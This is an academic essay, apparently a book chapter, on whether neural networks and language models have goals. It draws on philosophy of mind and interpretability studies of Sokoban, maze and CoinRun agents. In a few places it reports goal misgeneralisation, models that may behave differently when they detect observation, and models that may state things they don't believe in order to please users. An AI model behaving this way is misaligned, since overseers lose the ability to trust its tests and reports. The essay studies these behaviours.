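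Researchers can often detect a table by testing a system on situations that its makers left out. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes such a test on a network that plays Othello. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and researchers left all games that began with one of those moves out of the network's training. The network did equally well on those games, so it can't simply have been retrieving stored games. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that the network relies partly on a large collection of narrow rules, which is somewhere between a table and a general method.

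Block was writing about intelligence, so applying his argument to goals takes a further step. Someone who takes that step would count finding a complete lookup table inside a system as evidence against a description of its goal, even if every prediction based on that description had come true.

### A network that stored sixteen propositions

The chess program at least contained explicit representations of some things. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, considered systems in which it is hard to find any. By folk psychology they meant the everyday theory that explains what people do by their beliefs and desires. They argued that it treats these states as having three features:

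- They are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
- They are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and we use the content to generalise, as when we say that people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
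- They are causally effective. They help to produce other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

Their example of the third feature is about desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. When she goes there, both desires may have led her to go, or only her desire to see her assistant may have, with her desire to send e-mail playing no part. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about which desires led her to go.

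Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network to sort sixteen propositions into true and false. Ten were true, such as "fish have gills", and six were false, such as "cats have fins". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. For "dogs have fur", the first half of the string stood for dogs and the second half for having fur. They trained the network until its output was consistently above 0.9 for the true propositions and below 0.1 for the false ones. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

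The trained network had stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stored only that. Many weights and hidden units contributed to each answer, and each contributed to answers about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a role in a given answer. They also trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be singled out as the added proposition.

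They also argued that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that a researcher who described these networks by their weights and units would find nothing in common to generalise about. They called the set of such networks "chaotically disjunctive". They credit Fodor with suggesting this way of making the point, even though he had used the variety of mechanisms to defend psychology. Whether that variety supports or undermines the case for beliefs and desires seems to depend on whether we expect the science of the mechanism to recognise them as kinds.

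Ramsey and colleagues concluded only that if the best psychological models of human memory turn out to be networks of this type, then beliefs do not exist. They thought the argument extended to desires. They did not try to show that human memory does work this way. They also accepted that replacing a theory does not always eliminate the things it describes. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that planets did not exist. Chemists, however, gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, because nothing in the new chemistry was similar enough to it. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would be abandoned, as phlogiston was, but conceded that deciding whether a new theory eliminates something is a judgement call.

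The argument also assumes that the network is a psychological model that competes with folk psychology. If the network only describes how a brain implements beliefs and desires, the two don't conflict. Someone who accepts explanations at more than one level could therefore reject the argument by denying this assumption.

### Looking for separate states in the network

Critics argued that the network had discrete states after all. One proposal was to identify a belief with the pattern of activation in the four hidden units when the network processes a proposition, since each proposition produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activation patterns don't last as beliefs do. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they rarely think about it, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

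Another suggestion was that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the right pattern. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a language model's lasting attitudes, which its weights would encode, from those in use, which its activations would encode. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but objected that they can't be active or idle separately, because the same weights underlie all of them. Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), replied with what they describe as a counterexample, a network in which representations that share units and connections are not all causally active together. A defender of the original argument can respond that whatever acts separately in such a network is, to that extent, not distributed.

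A third possibility was that the network encoded propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. Ramsey and colleagues had no proof that it didn't, and they admitted that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought it was up to their critics to give a reason to expect one.

Researchers can now look for separate encodings in much larger networks. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave that answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which places brought it back. A group of middle layers mattered most, apart from the end of the calculation, where one would expect an effect. By adjusting weights in those layers, they could change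 the model's answer to "Rome". The change carried over to related questions, so that the model's answer to how to see the tower was to fly to Rome.

This looks a lot like changing one belief and leaving the rest alone, but the change worked in only some directions. When given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who really believed the tower was in Rome could name the city when asked about the tower, and the tower when asked about the city. So the experiment found something more separate than Ramsey and colleagues expected, but less unified than an ordinary belief. The experiment also dealt with facts, and Chalmers notes that the method does not currently apply to goals.

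### Does folk psychology need separate states?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts for the sake of argument that the network has no separate part for each proposition, but denies that this shows, as Ramsey and colleagues claim, that no particular proposition plays a causal role. Their conclusion follows only if a state must have its own separate part to cause anything, and they give no argument for this. A representation spread over many units can still have effects.

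Egan adds that things that are separate at one level of description need not be separate at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease even if the chemical structure that realises it has no distinct role in biochemistry. Her general point doesn't depend on this example, which doesn't fit well because biologists trace the disease to a change in a single letter of DNA, a distinct cause at the chemical level too.

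On Egan's account, folk psychology requires beliefs and desires to be internal states that have contents and cause behaviour, but it leaves open how the system realises them. She points out that by the age of six or seven, children can explain people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how these states are built.

Even this modest requirement goes beyond behaviour. Egan imagines a robot that acts exactly like a person because Martian scientists are moving it by remote control. We could predict it by attributing beliefs and desires to it, but the ones that cause its behaviour belong to the Martians. In a real case from the eighteenth century, audiences in Europe played chess against a machine called the Turk, with a human player hidden inside. Someone who opened the cabinet would have learned that the goal of winning was not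 the machine's. The corresponding discovery about a neural network would be that something outside it was choosing its outputs.

Alice is a harder case for Egan. Suppose either of her desires would have been enough to take her to the office. Removing one alone would then leave her behaviour unchanged, so we can't tell which was active by asking what she would have done without it. If there is still a fact about which desire moved her, it seems to be about what was happening inside her at the time. Egan can say that the current pattern of activation realised one desire and not the other. But then the two desires must at least be distinguishable in the activations, even if the weights store them together. Folk psychology may not require goals to be stored separately, but it does seem to require separable activity whenever we say which of two goals produced an action.

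### Logging a model's thoughts

Language models have revived the dispute, because researchers can inspect every weight and activation in them. Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. He argues that finding concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers identified the complete proposition, the model might believe it, want it to be true or merely be supposing it.

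His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would record a model's most important attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log would list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. An extended version would also record which earlier attitudes led to which later ones. For Alice, it would record which desire led her to go to the office.

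Chalmers is willing to use a broad notion of a goal, on which even a thermostat has one, such as bringing the room to 70 degrees. He doesn't require the model to contain sentence-like symbols or to be built around beliefs and desires. A discovery about mechanism is therefore unlikely to convince him that a model has no goals at all, but it could show that a particular entry in the log was wrong, for instance if the state recorded as the goal of winning did nothing to move play towards a win.

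He also describes himself as a pluralist about explanation. He says an algorithmic explanation will often predict a model's behaviour better, while an explanation in terms of attitudes gives reasons and captures generalisations that the algorithm leaves out. He can hold this and still think that a model's computations and surroundings determine its attitudes.

### Representation without a settled goal

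Goldstein and Levinstein separate two questions that the older debate often treated as one: whether language models represent the world, and whether they are disposed to act in the ways that beliefs and desires require. They are fairly confident that models do represent the world, and find evidence that models satisfy each of the main philosophical theories of representation. Besides results from probes and steering, they cite a finding that a model trained only on text can have internal patterns for colour words whose similarities resemble those people see between colours.

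Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second question open. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software over many steps, make plans, follow them and revise them when a test fails, so it is natural to describe them as having goals. But users set those goals, and the agents' behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from training and instructions rather than a coherent set of desires. The problem Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is instability, because a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a single goal pursued by various means.

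They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a different agent, so that a model playing chess wants to win and the same model writing a poem has no interest in chess. The other is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Evidence from inside the model could help decide between them. If the model's internal answer to a question stayed the same while its stated answer changed with the wording, that would support the second reply. If both changed together, that would support the first, or the view that the model has no settled belief.

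Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists than for those who, like Dennett, start from behaviour, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but much less evidence about its behaviour than about human behaviour. But representationalists also need the representation to play the right role in guiding behaviour. If a state represented a goal but did not guide behaviour consistently across prompts, it would be doubtful whether it was a desire.

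### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that complete access to the internals helps as much as this suggests. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer might accept, for the length of a trial, that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what a person accepts can change with what is at stake.

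If a probe can tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, it has found something that correlates with truth. But a model that merely accepted the true statements might produce the same result, since accepted claims also guide output, cohere with one another and appear across many subjects. The probe might also have found a property close to truth, such as being widely believed by experts. Some early probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed when researchers tested them on negated ones.

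Friedman and Duede say that to separate belief from acceptance, we have to see what the system does as the evidence and the stakes change. They therefore want research to begin with behaviour across many contexts, with different instructions, earlier conversations and available tools. They describe a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues that asked models, for instance, whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, their stated opinions and their choices often shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

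They find a parallel in research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They didn't realise until they watched the fish hunt that such signals come mostly from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they had missed. This is a good argument for studying behaviour before looking for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is more fundamental, since the scientists eventually found a mechanism that explained it.

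The objection about acceptance is also less specific to probes than it appears. Researchers can vary the stakes and the evidence while they read the activations, and see whether the supposed belief stays the same. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests have a weakness too, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. They ask for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. A model that recognises tests could pass them without having the goal, and then they would not be severe. Friedman and Duede would not give up a goal description because of a probe's reading alone, but they could use the reading to choose a new situation to test.

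Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. According to Friedman and Duede, they argue that mechanistic evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states. Goldstein and Levinstein report that they start their own case for beliefs and desires directly from the fact that language models answer questions and make suggestions. To show the limits of mechanistic evidence, Cappelen and Dever imagine a human brain with a module that constrains what it does but is not part of its neural circuits. Recording neurons would never reveal the module, but nobody could explain how the brain works without it.

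The example shows that a partial view of a mechanism can miss something essential. It is less convincing about language models, because researchers can inspect every number that affects the output, so anything hidden must be a pattern in those numbers that they have not yet recognised. The claim that mechanistic evidence is unnecessary is more plausible, at least for some goals, but it concerns only evidence and leaves open whether the mechanism makes a goal description true. If answering questions and making suggestions were enough for having beliefs and desires, almost nothing inside a model could count against its having them, and Block's table would have them too.

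## A Sokoban-playing network whose planning was found inside it

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make the level impossible. Playing well seems to require planning. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network that plays very well, although they had built no planning procedure into it. This raised the question of whether the network plans, and what would make it true that it does.

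In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained their network by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels and a small penalty for every move. Unlike a conventional planning program, the network was not given a model of the game's rules or a method for searching through possible sequences of moves.

The network stores information in grids of numbers called channels, with one number for each square of the board. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers of 32 channels, or 96 in all. It runs through the three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move. Within a layer, small blocks of weights called kernels calculate the new number for a square from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours. The same kernels apply to every square.

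Guez and colleagues took what they called "a behaviourist approach", defining planning by the network's behaviour rather than its inner workings. They looked for three signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from limited data and making good use of extra time. The network solved 99% of levels that were not in its training data, compared with 84% for a model with a built-in component for simulating future moves. To test the effect of extra time, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The delay did not improve the results of a simpler network with memory.

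Anyone who takes the intentional stance could say from this behaviour alone that the network plans. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, in which case it would be misleading to explain the network's success by saying "it is working out how to get that box to that target".

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and set a stricter standard. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

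Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would push a box off it later in the level and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square and from which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers, or activations, that one layer held for that square. The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe. In the second layer, the box-push probe scored 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions. A probe given the square itself instead of the activations scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, so the successful probes were not computing the pushes themselves.

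When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of moves. Probes that predicted its moves up to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given just the board.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the network took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

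| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For boxes, the first-layer results are not much better than the control's, but the third-layer results are hard to explain unless the arrows guide the pushes.

The arrows also explain why extra time helps. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a box and its target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target earned an immediate reward but blocked the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. During those steps, the planned route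 grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the network changed its plan for the nearer box.

The network sometimes gains thinking time on its own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the player often walked in a circle near the start of a level, even though every step carried a penalty. Forcing the network to think for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The researchers also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these did so in place of much of the circling. The description "it paces to gain time" is therefore well supported by behaviour and probes, although no one has traced the mechanism that starts the pacing.

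### How one plan forms

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the network will push a box right from that square. They counted 20 channels for box movements, 10 for player movements and 29 that combined directions. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the 59.

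In one of their examples, a box has to move down and to the right to reach its target, and going down first is as good as going right first.

1. Kernels that respond to the box and the target raise the numbers on nearby squares in the box-down and box-right channels. By the second run through the layers, the beginnings of both routes are visible.
2. Other kernels extend the routes. One raises the box-right number on the next square to the right, and a counterpart works backwards from the target. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which allows a route to turn.
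3. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which stop a route from running through a wall or past its target.
4. On the square where the box stands, the two directions compete. Each channel's activation suppresses the other's, and the down channel reinforces itself slightly more. By the end of the calculation for the second move, down has won.
5. Channels for the player's movements copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the player has to stand above a box to push it down. Four further channels pick out the next move, and four more spread it across the board, where the output stage reads it.

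Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps. When they removed the kernels through which the down and right channels suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also tried to change the network's next move by editing the box channels, and succeeded in 86.3% of cases. Editing the last four channels worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels only pass on a move the network has already selected.

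The network can also abandon a route. If a route runs into a wall, the negative number there spreads back along it, weakening the route until an alternative takes over. In one test, the researchers made such negative numbers positive in the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, which kept the network from abandoning the route in 85.1% of cases.

Suppose someone watching the network says, "It is heading for that target." The statement is true if a chain of activation leads from a box to that target and is going to control the pushes. It can become true or false before the change is visible in the network's behaviour. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the network at first planned to push two boxes onto the leftmost target, the only one that the upper box could reach. By the fifth run through the layers, when the player had made just one move, the plan for the lower box led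 to a different target. An observer who said at the start that the network was taking the lower box to the leftmost target would have been right for only a small part of the level, and only someone reading the activations could have known this.

No single part of the network seems to stand for the target it is heading for. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to identify the next target, but its F1 score was only 0.54. Even in the best case, edits based on it had the intended effect 13.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for their probe for box directions. The probe may simply have been poor. For the player's movements, edits based on a probe worked 20.7% of the time, but direct edits to the channels later worked 53.2% of the time. If there is no such part, a follower of Fodor would have to accept that the network represents the target by marking its location and planning a route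 that ends there. That seems enough to count as representing the target, since the marked location helps to produce the route and the route produces the pushes.

### Revising and extending the goal description

An observer would say that the network prefers short routes. It usually takes them, and training penalized it for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it instead favours whichever route it completes first. It normally completes a short route first because the kernels extend each route by only a few squares at a time. To separate the two preferences, they started a level with two routes already written into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the 13-square route, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two,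 the network chose the short one.

The revised description covers both ordinary levels and the situation the experimenters created, and it explains why "It prefers short routes" usually works. The original description is still a good guide in ordinary levels, where the detail about completion is close to conditionally irrelevant. Someone could even insist that it is true, since the network would not get into the experimenters' situation by itself.

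The mechanism also explains a failure that the goal description "it wants the boxes on the targets" does not. The network was trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares. After researchers replaced its output stage with one that could handle larger boards, it solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it had to think. It was still trying to deliver the boxes, but the activation faded as the route got longer, so the plan never reached the other end. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, a repair nobody could have worked out from the goal description alone, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25.

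They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue a goal by reasoning internally. They argue that activation spreads from targets and obstacles much as estimates of future reward would, and that it determines which of the competing routes the network takes. In 2024 they reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans. The later results make comparison between routes much more plausible, though the winning route's activation doesn't measure how much reward that route will earn, because it leaves out the penalty for each step.

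The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They don't know how the network decides when to leave one box halfway and work on another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the whole plan. They found similar channels and extension kernels in four other networks of the same design, trained separately. This helps the case for Kim's local reductions, since one account of "heading for that target" may cover all five. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of a different type, but that network may form its plans differently.

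### Changing the part and changing the whole

Philosophers of science have tried to say when something inside a system belongs to the mechanism for what the system does. The best-known test comes from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes it, an activity counts if it meets two conditions:

- the thing that performs it is a part of the system;
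- the two are mutually manipulable, which means that intervening on the part's activity can change what the whole does, and intervening on what the whole does can change the part's activity.

In the Sokoban network, the part is a set of path channels, and the whole network's behaviour is taking a particular box to a particular target by a particular route. The edits to the arrows and channels provide the first half of the evidence for mutual manipulability. The second half comes from levels that Bush and colleagues altered during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new plan that went round it. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the plan changed in three of the five examples they show. The second half is weaker because it consists of illustrations rather than success rates over hundreds of levels.

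Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini object that the test requires an impossible intervention. An ideal intervention on a whole would have to change it independently of its own parts. Adding a wall, for example, doesn't intervene on the route alone, because it changes the input, which changes the activations, which change the route. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that such criticisms conflate different aspects of the problem. For this network, we can set the dispute aside and rely on the simpler claim that the plan lies on the causal path from the board to the moves. Changing the board changes the plan, and changing the plan while the board stays the same changes the moves.

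Passing the test does not establish explanatory dependence, because mutual manipulability runs in both directions and explanatory dependence runs in only one. To show which way the dependence runs, we need the asymmetry from the original argument for dependence, which also holds here. We can describe a kernel without mentioning goals, as a rule for multiplying and adding numbers on neighbouring squares. But before the network has moved, we can't say what makes it true that it is heading for one target and not another without mentioning the activations.

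The name "box-right channel" refers to what the network is going to do, and the researchers had to compare the channel's activation with later pushes to find it. But the same arithmetic would produce the same pushes without their labels.

### What competence requires of a mechanism

The extension kernels contain part of a model of the game. A kernel that shifts activation one square to the right reflects the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues discovered this by examining the weights. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for a broad class of agents, we can know that there is a model without looking inside. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

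- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent has at least two possible actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state does not change over time.
- The agent takes a goal as an instruction and follows a deterministic policy, or rule for choosing actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, with n greater than 1, or a choice between such sequences.
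- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

It follows that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose an action has its usual effect half the time, so P = 0.5. If the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0) at goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. An agent guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5) must handle goals with up to 101 sub-goals to give the same accuracy.

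The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent has to try it 100 times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" as r rises to about 70, so the switching point reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no such method works for agents that are good only at goals one step ahead, because the policy of such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

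They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The original proof requires the agent to see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't.

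The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, because some states can't be reached from others (a box pushed into a corner stays there) and the network can't take a new goal as an instruction. The model in its kernels is therefore a separate finding and doesn't confirm the theorem's prediction.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the information is in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not establish that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table with a good action for every situation and goal would also meet the assumptions, and we could recover the same probabilities from it. So we can infer from an agent's competence some of the information its mechanism must contain, but not whether the mechanism has anything like path channels.

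The theorem lets us infer something about a mechanism from facts about goals, whereas interpretability researchers usually hope to infer goals from mechanisms. But how we find something out does not settle what explains it. A particular agent reaches distant goals because of what it has learned about its world, even if we discover what it has learned by watching it reach them. The theorem explains the more general fact that every agent with this kind of competence has this information in its policy.

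Training explains how the Sokoban network's mechanism arose. The network has its kernels because they helped it deliver boxes, and the pattern by which competing directions suppress each other appeared in the first 1% of training. This might seem to be an explanation in terms of goals, but it cites past rewards and the changes they made to the weights, not the goal that the trained network has now.

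## Maze-running agents whose goal divides or blurs on inspection

The Sokoban planner's goal was never much in doubt, and looking inside mostly helped to explain how it pursued that goal. The goal is less clear for the maze network that sometimes ignores its cheese. That network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping the abilities it learned in training when it enters a new environment, but using them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent bumps into walls or gets stuck, its capabilities have failed to generalise. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any system that learns, and adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment.

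### When the cheese moved

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size. The larger the region, the more often the agents found cheese in other parts of the maze, but they relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

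Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network from this series with a five-by-five-square training region. They ran it in thousands of new mazes and kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside that region and the maze had a "decision square", a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs.

An observer who always predicted "it will get the cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. As each distance grew, the network became less likely to go for the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and without it the model's accuracy fell to 75.9%. The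 straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is the strangest of the three, because an agent that has to walk around walls has no use for it. Mini and colleagues suspect that it influences the network, but they are less sure of this than of the effect of the number of steps.

### What looking inside added

Mini and colleagues tested what the eleven cheese-tracking grids contribute by replacing the grids' activations with activations recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affect the move mainly by carrying the cheese's position, but they must carry some other information too.

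Editing the grids redirected the network only partly. The researchers removed the cheese, tried to steer the network to each square of a maze in turn, and calculated its average probability of taking the right step along the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the network has less than a 3% chance of walking ten squares without a wrong move. Redirection worked best for targets close to the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network probably also respond to cheese.

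The researchers also recorded the activations with and without cheese in the same maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it from the activations during a run made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. They made a second vector from a maze altered so that a path led to the extreme top right. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go there. Subtracting the first vector and adding the second at the same time produced both effects.

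The cheese vector seems to mostly carry the cheese's location, so, like the eleven grids, it may be closer to a belief than to a desire. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Neither vector clearly works as a desire, because adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek cheese any more than before, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

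### Cheese, corner or both?

This network went for the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. "It wants the cheese" is therefore a better description than "it wants the corner", but it is still wrong in more than a quarter of those mazes. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The behavioural statistics already supported this conclusion. The edits added evidence that the two tendencies are partly separate, since the researchers could weaken one and leave the other working.

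Even two goals may be too few to describe the network, since in some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In an earlier account of the work, Mini and colleagues admitted that they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed other behaviour as exceptions.

Near the end of the network's calculation, the two goals become hard to tell apart. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines channel 121, a grid of activations at this stage that are high when the network is about to go up. At forks where this channel was very active, cheese in the training region was almost always upwards. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed it. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner raised the network's success rate from 40% to 52%.

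The post's hypothesis is that many parts of the network push for a direction, sometimes the one that leads to the cheese and sometimes the one to the corner, and the last layers add up the pushes. If so, a push upwards can serve either goal, and any separate drives must exist earlier in the calculation. The best short description available is that the agent has two drives, and cheese matters more when it is near the fork and the corner. But nobody has traced the mechanism that selects between the drives, and distance affects the choice gradually, so there may be no point at which one goal takes over from the other.

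Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents had a goal that divided differently. They trained it on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs to the right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. To find out whether it was heading for the wall or just heading right, they made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

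This agent also had a part called the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have concluded that its goal was to be at the wall and predicted its moves wrongly. To infer a network's goal from a part that assigns value to outcomes, we also need to know whether that part controls what the network does.

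### A language model on a grid

The maze network learned its goal from rewards, but Arghal and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B its goal in a prompt, telling it to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible. They used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with six densities of walls, from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two squares. For each combination of size and density, they made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes and counted a move as correct if it lay on one of them.

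| Width of grid | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the map recovered from activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

Walls made the task harder too. Every move was correct on open floors, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes.

Rotating the grid would reveal a preference for the top right corner like the maze network's. Arghal and colleagues therefore reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, and exchanged the starting square with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is good evidence that the model was heading for the marked square, and the test required no access to the activations.

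The probes recovered only a rough map of the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained them on activations from just before the model began its written reasoning, to predict whether each square held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better type of probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It rarely missed the goal, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

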